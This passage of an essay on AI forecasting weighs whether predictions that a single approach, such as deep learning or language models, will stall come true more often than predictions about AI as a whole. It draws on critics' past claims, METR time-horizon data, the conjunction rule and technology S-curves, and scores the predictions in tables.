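- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus (2022), writing in Fortune with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, said that an AGI would have to manage at least three of the five tasks. Musk did not take the bet. The deadline has not arrived, but AI had made great progress on several of the tasks by the end of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a computer-checked version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest possible choices for the last task. Strict judges could still side with Marcus, since he wrote "reliably" and "any", and human programmers rarely write 10,000 lines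 without a bug.

In 2024 Marcus offered Musk another bet, over a claim that AI would be able to do any intellectual work a human can do by the end of 2025. Marcus pointed out that he needed only one counterexample to win. His prediction was correct, but it was only that AI would not reach that level by a certain date, which could be true even if AI was improving quickly. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus said they left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

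### LeCun, Chollet and Sutton

Three other critics helped build the methods they criticise. Yann LeCun, who pioneered networks for recognising images, doubted that a machine could learn from text how the physical world works. In a January 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. ChatGPT could explain it before the end of the year. LeCun's example may have been in its training data, but language models also handle new examples, such as a cup on a tray.

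LeCun made a dated prediction at a debate in New York in March 2023. He said that within five years nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models, which write their answers one piece at a time, as language models do. He supported this with a formula. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere wrong, an answer of n pieces is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

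With an error rate of 1% per piece, a 100-piece answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-piece answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Current models often correct mistakes in their own working. The five years in LeCun's prediction end in March 2028, and at the end of 2026 the leading language models were still autoregressive.

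In December 2017, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the narrower claim that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. Marcus quoted the claim at the head of his 2018 paper. Chollet's claim was fair for some standard tests, such as the ImageNet contest, where the winning error rate had fallen from about 15% in 2012 to about 2% in 2017, leaving little to gain. But it was a poor guide to how networks would do on other problems.

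In 2019 Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of the ability to learn something new. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. He kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could memorise the answers. GPT-3 solved none, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5%. When Chollet and a partner launched a prize for solving the test in June 2024, they wrote on their website that "AGI progress has stalled" and that the field needed new ideas.

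Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the contest's spending limit, and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He said that making GPT-4 bigger could not have achieved it, and guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning. An OpenAI researcher replied that o3 was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Chollet's group released a harder version of the test in March 2025. The leading models at first scored only a few per cent on it, but by February 2026 a Google model had reached about 85%.

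In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people used this to defend scaling up language models, but Sutton disagreed. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and DeepMind's David Silver wrote that progress from human data alone was slowing, and that agents would have to learn from the results of their own actions. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton said that language models imitate people, have no goals in the world and don't learn from what happens to them. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He gave no date, so the ten-year check will be in 2035.

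### Claims that scaling had hit a wall

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Within days, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall". In a talk that December, Sutskever said that computing power was still growing but the supply of text was not, because "we have but one internet".

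OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its own figures suggest that both sides were partly right. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, so more pre-training had helped. But o3-mini, a much smaller model trained to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 87%.

A month later the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Among respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Someone could give that answer and still expect decades of further gains, because the question was about one very distant goal, but newspapers often treated the result as evidence that progress was ending. The question was also unclear about whether reinforcement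 learning counted as a current approach, which matters a great deal for scoring the answers later.

The doubts returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had sped up, but less than he had thought possible. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, but no very large jump had followed, even though developers had greatly increased both reinforcement learning and the size of their training runs. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer term.

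In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He expected existing methods to keep improving for some time without reaching what he was looking for. The claims about pre-training have held up better than the headlines about a wall, which many readers took to mean that AI as a whole was stalling.

### How far language models had come by the end of 2026

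The research organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the longest horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, with a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR added harder tasks between the two estimates, so they are not strictly comparable, but taken at face value they amount to five doublings in 20 months.

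ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 20 hours could be as short as 9 hours or as long as 46.

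Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also covers tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks charts like METR's mislead people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on the METR trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would suggest. This is a good reason to doubt that AI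 can do a week of real office work unaided, but it doesn't show a stall, since OpenAI's figure was rising.

Marcus's criticism of neural networks' reliability has held up better. In 2018 he cited an experiment in which researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 networks fell from 75% to 36%. Kelly and colleagues at Google studied a milder form of the problem with 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of the question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with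 text.

Models do worse on this test than they would on typical easy questions, because each set of questions began with one that at least one model had got wrong. Still, one failure in fifty can be too many for a model left in charge of a repetitive job. Marcus's warning that people could not fully trust deep learning's answers was still correct in 2026, though models were far more reliable than in 2018.

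### The same approach or a different one?

The models of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, often trying several ideas, and they can write and run programs and use the results. Whether the critics were right depends a good deal on whether these changes are improvements to the approach they criticised or additions from outside it.

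| Prediction | If the additions belong to the approach | If they are new ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2018: common sense is outside deep learning's scope | Failed | Failed, since GPT-4 answered such questions before most of the additions |
| Marcus, 2022: larger models may already be reaching their limits | Failed | Failed for GPT-4; arguable for later models |
| LeCun, 2022: no model will learn from text that objects move with a table | Failed | Failed |
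| LeCun, 2023: errors will make long answers useless | Failed | Arguable, since reinforcement learning taught models to correct themselves |
| Chollet, 2024: bigger language models will not solve ARC | Failed within a year | Held |
| Sutskever, 2024: gains from pre-training have levelled off | Partly held, but other training kept the approach improving | Partly held |
| Sutton, 2025: systems that learn from experience will overtake language models | Too early to score | Too early to score |

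They are arguably new ingredients, because some critics had asked for them. Sutton wanted machines to learn from the results of their actions, and Chollet wanted them to search for solutions. In 2018 Marcus recommended building "microprocessor-like operations" into neural networks, and a model that runs its own programs has something close to that. According to You On AI's *Gary Marcus*, Marcus believes such systems have "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", which combines neural networks with symbols. The additions have also mattered a lot. The research institute Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, but warned that other abilities might not have sped up in the same way.

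Defenders of deep learning reply that reinforcement learning was always part of it, because it adjusts the connections in the same network and nobody writes down the knowledge that the network gains. Marcus himself treated it that way in 2018, when he cited DeepMind's game-playing networks, which learned by reinforcement, as evidence of deep learning's weaknesses. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had already predicted in a 2015 review in *Nature* that vision systems would use reinforcement learning to decide where to look, and that major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. The defenders' reply is convincing, because if a failure of reinforcement learning counted as evidence about deep learning in 2018, its later success must count too.

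The programs that models write and run are a better example of something new. People designed the programming languages, and a computer executes each line by exact symbolic rules. A model that can run code is therefore a hybrid, much as AlphaGo was, and its successes can't refute a prediction about networks alone. But unlike the rules of an expert system, the tool that runs the code contains no knowledge of the problem, and the network determines what code to write.

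In 2024 DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, with the help of a program that checked every step of a proof. In 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker or any other tool. The 2025 result is hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that networks could not reason well without symbols. He can still argue that symbols make many systems more dependable, and developers evidently agree, since they keep supplying symbolic tools.

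LeCun still thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", networks that learn to predict what will happen in a scene instead of which word comes next. World models are also neural networks that learn from data, so even if they overtake language models, that will not show that neural networks stalled.

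## Why predictions about one approach should succeed more often

Even if LeCun is right that language models will stall, AI could keep improving through the world models he is building. AI as a whole would stall only if both approaches did, along with everything else anyone tries. This difference in probability is the main reason to expect predictions about one approach to come true more often than predictions about the whole field. People also argue that new approaches keep appearing, that the limits of a single approach are easier to work out, and that single technologies tend to level off. The first argument is sound, though it proves less than it seems to, and the other three are weaker.

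### Every approach has to stall

Suppose someone predicts that no system of any kind will score above 90% on a certain test by 2036. If that comes true, no rule-based program or neural network will have scored that high. The field-wide prediction therefore can't be more probable than the same prediction about any one approach. The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, whether or not one affects the other. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

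The size of the gap depends heavily on how strongly the approaches' outcomes are correlated. Suppose four approaches each have an 80% chance of stalling below the stated level. If they are independent, the chance that all four stall is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. If they always stall or succeed together, the chance is 0.80, and the field-wide prediction is as likely to be right as the prediction about one approach.

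| How the four approaches are connected | Chance that all four stall |
|---|---|
| Only one can succeed, because it takes the others' money and staff | 0.20 |
| They are independent | 0.41 |
| There is a 50% chance of an obstacle that stops all four | 0.56 |
| They stall or succeed together | 0.80 |

In the first row, each approach has a 20% chance of being the winner, so the chance that one of them wins is 80%. The third row assumes that if the shared obstacle doesn't appear, each approach stalls independently with probability 0.6. Each approach still has an 80% chance of stalling overall, and the chance that all of them stall is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁴.

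Approaches can fail together because they use the same hardware, data or people. Slow computers held back both chess programs and neural networks in the 1960s. Language models and world models now train on much the same processors, so a long interruption in the supply of advanced chips would slow both. IBM's statistical translator and the first neural translators both needed large collections of documents in two languages. Funders can also lose confidence in a whole field at once, as British funders did after the Lighthill report. But one approach's failure can help another when its researchers switch. When the neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of ideas, its members learned LISP and built the robot Shakey.

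The rule applies only if both predictions use the same fixed level of performance. Suppose the best rule-based translator stays at 70% of sentences correct while a statistical one climbs from 40% to 60%. The field has stalled on this measure because the best available translation hasn't improved, even though the statistical approach is still improving. If the predictions set different goals, the field-wide one can be more likely to be right. Marcus's prediction that no AI would be able to do all human intellectual work by the end of 2025 covered every approach, yet it was much more likely to be right than a prediction that language models would not improve at mathematics that year.

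The list of approaches must also include combinations. Even if AlphaGo's networks and its tree search had each stalled below professional level on their own, the two together would still have beaten professionals. A forecaster who multiplies the chances that each of four pure approaches will stall, but leaves out combinations, will overestimate the chance that the whole field stalls.

People often break the conjunction rule without noticing. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place. In another experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. They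 ranked her being a feminist bank teller as more probable than her being a bank teller. Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability made the same mistake.

The two psychologists' earlier article *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes a closer parallel to forecasting AI. People chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% of the marbles were red, with each marble returned after its draw. The other was on drawing a red marble in a single try from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred the second bet, although the first had a slightly better chance of winning (1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%). Similarly, if seven independent approaches to AI each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 52% chance that at least one will succeed. A critic could examine them one at a time, correctly find each unpromising, and wrongly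 conclude that the field will probably fail. The experiment makes it plausible that critics of AI have made this mistake, but doesn't prove that they have.

### Approaches that nobody has thought of yet

So far the calculation includes only existing approaches, but a prediction about the whole field also covers any that people invent before the deadline. Armstrong and colleagues fault Dreyfus for not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods for the problems he had described.

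A simple model shows how much the length of the forecast matters. Suppose new approaches appear at random at a constant average rate of one every 20 years. The chance that none appears in the next t years is then

e^(−t/20)

where e is about 2.718. This gives 0.61 for 10 years and 0.14 for 40 years, and it keeps falling towards zero. Someone who thinks every existing approach is stuck can therefore reasonably predict a field-wide stall for the next decade. To extend the prediction to 40 years, the same person would need a reason to think that new ideas will stop coming, or that they won't work.

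Many new ideas don't work. If only half of new approaches can pass the level in question, a useful one appears every 40 years on average, and the chance that none appears rises to 0.78 over 10 years and 0.37 over 40. Even good ideas can take a long time to produce results. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams demonstrated backpropagation in 1986, but neural networks did not become the dominant method for image recognition until the 2010s. These failures and delays make short-term predictions about the whole field more likely to succeed than they are in the basic model.

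The rate of one in 20 years is only an illustration, and a real rate is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as new. If backpropagation and the transformer count, new approaches have appeared often. But if a new approach has to change the core assumptions, those were new methods within an old approach. Hand-written rules and trained networks both date from the 1950s, so on this stricter count AI has had very few new approaches since, and its biggest turnaround was the revival of an old one. A revival keeps the field progressing just as well as a new approach would, but the difference matters a great deal to the comparison, because a revival refutes predictions that the approach was finished as well as predictions that AI was.

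It is also unclear whether anyone can forecast inventions. According to Mises Wire, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can rationally predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a future discovery would already know it. This is an equally good objection to describing the next approach in detail and to being certain that there won't be one. But it doesn't rule out estimating how often new approaches appear, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which.

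Insurers have records of thousands of fires, but AI has had only a handful of new approaches. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which is progress from more work and money, from insight, which needs an unexpected idea. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, but it is much harder to predict when an insight will come. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had worked on for well over a century. Even with that long record, there was no good way to predict when a proof would come.

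The rate at which new ideas appear may not be constant either. Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, which should produce more ideas. But if success draws researchers to the winning approach, as Lu, Bao and colleagues suggest in their preprint, the supply of different ideas could shrink while the field grows.

### Working out a limit

Researchers can write down the core assumptions of one approach, and critics can work out what follows from them, as Minsky and Papert did for single-layer perceptrons. A critic of the whole field needs a premise that is true of rule-based programs, neural networks and any future approach. The arguments from Gödel's theorem are attempts to find such a premise.

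Such premises tend to be either too weak to matter or too specific to apply to all of AI. Papert granted that computers have limits, since no computer can draw a round square or decide which statements of standard logic are provable, but he added that people can't do these things either. Knowing that a limit exists would not help researchers unless they knew where it was. When Dreyfus tried to locate it, he drew on difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs, and Papert accused him of turning these into obstacles for all possible programs.

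Research on expert judgement gives another reason to trust critics of one approach more than critics of AI as a whole. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list of conditions in which experts tend to judge well, such as when they can break a problem into parts and get feedback. Someone who doubts that a hand-written grammar can translate Russian can study the grammar, test it on new sentences and quickly find where it fails. Nobody can study and test every program that might ever be written.

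A broad prediction can still be reliable. The law of conservation of energy implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work, whatever its design. That prediction is much broader than an engineer's opinion that one engine will perform poorly, but it is also much safer, because physicists have tested the law thoroughly. A prediction about all of AI could be just as safe if it rested on an equally well-supported theory. Computer science has general theorems, such as the one by Turing that Penrose relied on, but no comparable theory shows that machines can't translate, diagnose illnesses or do research as well as people.

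Critics of a single approach also have less of an advantage when that approach is more flexible. Minsky and Papert could prove a lot about perceptrons because the features were so restricted. Modern networks have no such restrictions, so their critics have had to rely mainly on experiments and on guesses about what training will produce. LeCun offered a formula for the errors of language models, but it rested on assumptions that did not hold. Limits were therefore much easier to derive in 1969 than in 2022, which may be one reason recent predictions about neural networks have done so badly.

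### S-curves and plateaus

Many people who study technology expect performance to follow an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while engineers solve the first problems, then quickly as the technology attracts money and researchers, and slowly again near the top. *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) describes the usual engineering version, in which a mature technology approaches its natural limit and a new one begins its own S-curve. If AI develops like this, predictions that progress will level off should usually be right about one approach and wrong about the field as a whole.

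A 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets, by the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, contradicted the idea that a technology follows a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and then went flat again. In a working paper, Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lighting, which stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lighting improved enough to retake the lead. Someone who had predicted after 15 years that it would improve no further would have had convincing data, but would have been wrong.

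In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) modeled this pattern as waiting periods alternating with sudden steps. They tested the model on 25 technologies used in products such as car batteries, printers and computer screens. When they fitted it to the earlier part of the record, it predicted the most recent five years better than the standard S-curve models did.

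These findings may not carry over to AI. None of the 25 technologies was an AI method, and the researchers counted only products on sale, so a flat stretch could reflect regulation or a production problem while laboratories were still making progress. But neural networks have a similar history, since they seemed to have reached their limit around 1970 and again in the 1990s, and progress resumed both times. If approaches to AI often pause and then improve sharply, a prediction that one of them will make no progress for five years is much more likely to be right than a prediction that it has reached its limit.

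Even when a technology follows an S-curve, its early performance gives little indication of where it will level off. Two technologies might both start at a performance of 1 and at first improve by about 65% a year, though one will level off at 100 and the other at 1,000. After four years they have reached 6.9 and 7.3, a difference that ordinary measurement errors could hide. After 15 years they have reached 95 and 644. A critic who said in the fourth year that the first technology would level off at 100 would have been right, but nobody could have determined that from the data available then.

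A technology can also level off because people stop working on it. Sood and colleagues mention this explanation alongside physical limits, since firms may start investing in alternatives. In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) ask why a technology's progress would follow a regular S-curve if entrepreneurs' choices largely shape it. In the 1970s, neural networks had few researchers and little funding, so their slow progress was poor evidence of what they could do.

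Competition also complicates the earlier probability calculation. Sood and colleagues found that as more technologies competed in a market, performance improved in smaller, less frequent steps. Rivals may divide a limited supply of money and researchers. The earlier example gave each of four approaches an 80% chance of stalling. Adding four more might raise that chance for all eight, and the extra approaches would then protect the field less than simple multiplication suggests.

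### Whether the difference is trivial

A sceptic can accept the conjunction rule and still argue that critics of one approach may be right more often only because they claim less. A prediction that it will rain on Monday is more likely to be right than a prediction that it will rain every day next week, but that doesn't make the first forecaster more skilful.

This objection is correct about the forecasters. If eight of ten approaches stall within 20 years, a critic who dismisses all ten will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about them. To show skill, the critic has to pick out the two that will succeed, or at least be less confident about them. Shannon did something like this in 1963, when he doubted the near-term prospects of neural networks but not their long-term ones. Minsky and Papert failed this test with their conjecture about extra layers.

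The rule is still useful to people who hear forecasts, since the experiments with words and marbles suggest that they won't always apply it unprompted. But they can use it only to judge which of two matched predictions is safer, not whether either is likely. If neural networks have a 10% chance of stalling below some level and the whole field has an 8% chance, both predictions will probably fail. The common saying that predictions about one approach "tend to come true" needs evidence that approaches usually stall, which the rule can't provide.

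Real forecasts are rarely matched. Critics usually attack the approach that is getting the most attention, which often has the most money, the most researchers and the best recent results, and so may be the least likely to stall soon. People who make predictions about the whole field often choose a very distant goal, such as a machine that equals human intelligence in every respect. Differences like these could make the field-wide forecasts look more accurate, even though the conjunction rule holds in every case.

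### Predictions without a date

A prediction that an approach will stall is almost bound to come true if it gives no date. If an approach has a 5% chance each year of stopping for good, it has about a 40% chance of having stopped after 10 years and an 87% chance after 40. It may stop because it has hit a limit, because it already gets nearly full marks on every test people care about, or because everyone has moved on. A critic who wrote only that "this can't last" can count any of these outcomes as a success.

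A prediction becomes riskier with time if the critic names a level of ability that the approach will never reach. One successful system would refute "neural networks will never answer questions about everyday life," whereas "neural networks will stop improving one day" becomes safer as the years pass. It would therefore be unfair to compare a vague prediction about one approach with a precise one about the field, since "AI will stop improving one day" is also hard to refute.

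Even a precise prediction about one approach can go unrefuted partly because researchers abandon the approach and stop testing its limits. Bar-Hillel's narrower claim, that no program would match a qualified translator unless it learned, still holds in 2026. He gave good reasons for it, but very few people have tried to refute it since learning systems became dominant. Predictions about the whole field would escape testing in this way only if people gave up on AI altogether.

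### Past rescues and future ones

The argument that predictions that AI as a whole will stall should fail depends on researchers finding a new approach, or reviving a neglected one, whenever the leading approach gets stuck. This has happened several times in AI, but it may not happen again.

The model of new approaches can include this doubt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that useful new approaches will appear once every 10 years on average, and a 50% chance that no more exist. The expected rate is still one every 20 years, but the chance that none appears in the next 40 years is now about 0.51, compared with 0.14 when the forecaster was sure of the rate. Over longer periods this chance hardly changes, because it can never fall below 0.50. So predicting a long stall for the whole field is much less foolish for someone who seriously doubts that any useful approaches remain to be found.

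People often dismiss that doubt by citing Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and colleagues point out that computing kept growing exponentially through several changes in the underlying technology, so losing any one idea would probably not have stopped it. However, Sood and colleagues found that Moore's law doesn't hold across other markets, or even for every technology within a single market. They also cite Gordon Moore's suggestion that the law drove chip companies to invest heavily to keep up with the pace it predicted. That expectation may partly explain why computing kept improving for so long, and other fields may not have a similar one.

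Aviation has examples of both outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, an airliner that carried ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built," which was badly wrong. But the speed of airliners did stall. It rose quickly as jets replaced propellers, but most airliners have cruised at roughly 900 km an hour since the late 1950s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but no other supersonic airliner replaced it. Engineers knew how to build faster planes, but fuel costs and noise made them hard to justify. Extrapolating from the earlier replacements would have led a forecaster to expect another one, yet someone who predicted in 1960 that ordinary passengers would fly no faster for the rest of the century would have been right.

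## Whether the record shows the difference

A few famous examples fit the common reading well. Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer networks, and Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. The pattern is much harder to see when the other main cases are included. The outcomes below are as of the end of 2026 and follow the same scoring rule.

| Prediction | Scope | Measure | Period | Stated reason | Outcome |
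|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1963 | Brain-like networks | Spectacular results | 10 to 20 years | Too little known about nerve cells | Held |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 (narrow) | Programs that don't learn | Matching a qualified translator | None | Nobody can write down all the knowledge needed | Held |
| Dreyfus, 1965 (narrow) | Hand-written rules | Everyday language | None | Context and ambiguity | Held |
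| Minsky and Papert, 1969 (theorems) | Single-layer networks | Parity, connectedness | None | Proof | Held |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 (conjecture) | Many-layered networks | "Sterile" | None | The perceptron's virtues would not carry over | Failed |
| Dreyfus brothers, 1986 | Expert systems | Consistently matching experts | None | Expert intuition doesn't follow rules | Partly held |
| Papert, 1988 | Neural networks | Tasks of realistic size | None | The successes were toy problems | Failed |
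| Dreyfus, 1992 | Neural networks | Generalising as people do | None | Networks lack human bodies and needs | Failed |
| Wilks, 1994 | Statistical translation | 40% to 65% of sentences | None | Too many word sequences to count | Failed |
| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning | Common sense | None | Networks can't go beyond their training examples | Failed |
| Larson, 2021 | Machine learning | Guessing explanations | None | Generalising from examples is not enough | Failed |
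| Marcus, 2022 | Larger language models | Reasoning, common sense | Soon | Predicting words is not understanding | Failed |
| LeCun, 2022 | Models trained on text | Simple physical facts | None | No text explains them | Failed |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 (narrow) | Models trained on samples of language | Conversation | None | No sample is adequate | Failed |
| Chollet, 2024 | Bigger language models | ARC puzzles | None | The field needed new ideas | Disputed |
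| Sutskever, 2024 | Pre-training | Further gains | Already | Text is running out | Partly held |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 (broad) | All digital computers | Matching a qualified translator | None | As above | Failed |
| Taube, 1961 | All digital computers | Useful translation | None | Translation takes intuition | Failed |
| Dreyfus, 1965 (language) | All digital computers | Everyday language | None | Context and ambiguity | Failed |
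| Dreyfus, 1965 (chess) | All digital computers | People can always win some games | None | Too many moves to count out | Failed |
| ALPAC, 1966 | All digital computers | Useful translation | Immediate future | Poor test results | Partly held |
| Lighthill, 1972 (general system) | All digital computers | Learning and using broad knowledge | To 2000 | Combinatorial explosion | Held |
| Lighthill, 1972 (perception) | All digital computers | Handwriting; speech with a large vocabulary | None | Combinatorial explosion | Failed |
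| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 (broad) | All digital computers | Human intelligence as a whole | None | Nobody can model the brain | Undecided |
| Marcus, 2024 | All AI | Any human intellectual work | To end of 2025 | One exception is enough | Held |

Lucas, Penrose, Searle, and Fodor and Pylyshyn are not included because they set no limit on performance. McCarthy's warning about expert systems has no usable measure, and the deadlines for some recent predictions have not passed. Another historian could fairly include some of these critics' smaller claims.

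Nine of the 16 predictions about one approach or method failed, as did five of the nine about computers or AI in general, so the failure rate was 56% in both groups. Four of the 16 and two of the nine held. With so few cases, the true failure rates could plausibly differ by 40 percentage points in either direction, even if every case were independent.

Two of the paradigm-bound successes are also weak evidence. Minsky and Papert's theorems could not have failed, and Dreyfus's narrow claim only follows from his broad one. Without them, two of 14 paradigm-bound predictions held.

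The predictions' outcomes differ more clearly by the approach the critic attacked. None of the three predictions about hand-written rules failed outright, whereas nine of the 13 about neural networks and other learning systems did.

### The same predictions at four dates

Ten of the verdicts depend on the year in which someone checks.

| Prediction | 1975 | 1990 | 2005 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
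| Minsky and Papert: extra layers are sterile | Holding | In doubt | Failed | Failed |
| Papert: networks will scale badly | – | Holding | In doubt | Failed |
| Dreyfus: neural networks will probably fail | – | – | Holding | Failed |
| Wilks: statistical translation is at its ceiling | – | – | In doubt | Failed |
| Bar-Hillel: no computer will match a translator | Holding | Holding | Holding | Failed |
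| Taube: no computer will translate usefully | Holding | Partly holding | Partly holding | Failed |
| ALPAC: useful translation is not in prospect | Holding | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
| Dreyfus: no digital computer will cope with everyday language | Holding | Holding | Holding | Failed |
| Dreyfus: people will always win some chess games | Holding | Holding | Just holding | Failed |
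| Lighthill: handwriting and speech are out of reach | Holding | In doubt | Failed | Failed |

In 1975, all 12 predictions that critics had made so far looked right, whether they were about one approach or AI as a whole. Neural networks seemed finished, and no program could translate general text well. A historian writing then might have concluded that sceptics about AI were reliable.

By 1990 researchers at Bell Labs had trained a many-layered network to read handwritten postcodes, which cast doubt on both Minsky and Papert's conjecture and Lighthill's claim about handwriting. Banks were using such networks to read cheques well before 2005. Both predictions had failed by then, even though most AI researchers had again lost interest in neural networks. Dreyfus's claim about chess lasted longer than people tend to remember. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Kasparov still won individual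 games against leading programs in 2003.

As late as 2005, only one of the nine predictions about a single approach and one of the seven about all computers had failed. The other 12 failures came later. Eleven of them have much the same cause, which is that neural networks trained on huge collections of data worked far better than the critics expected. Chess is the exception. These 11 failures are therefore closer to one observation than to 11, and if that development had gone differently, most of the predictions in both groups would still look sound. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* makes the related point that deep learning researchers have proved sceptics wrong before, but the past doesn't predict the future.

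### How readers can create the pattern

The common reading, that narrow predictions came true and broad ones failed, could arise even if scope made no difference. Suppose ten critics each write that "computers" will never do a certain task, but discuss only rule-based programs. Rule-based programs never do it, but neural networks eventually do. Admirers of five of the critics quote them as having correctly predicted the limits of rule-based programs, while opponents of the other five quote them as having wrongly predicted the limits of computers. A historian who collects these quotations will find five narrow predictions that came true and five broad ones that failed, although all ten critics wrote the same thing.

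Something like this has happened to Dreyfus, whose admirers and opponents still disagree about what he meant by "digital computer". It has also happened to optimists. Muehlhauser notes that people often quote Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. They rarely mention that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

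Authors also restate their own claims. Marcus's 2018 paper *Deep learning: a critical appraisal* used the question "Is deep learning approaching a wall?" as a heading, and in 2022 he answered yes in the title of an article. His 2024 article, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but narrowed the claim to general intelligence. Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, pointed out that newer models had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus agreed that correct answers had become more likely, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He may be right, but a claim about an underlying problem is much harder to refute than a list of wrong answers.

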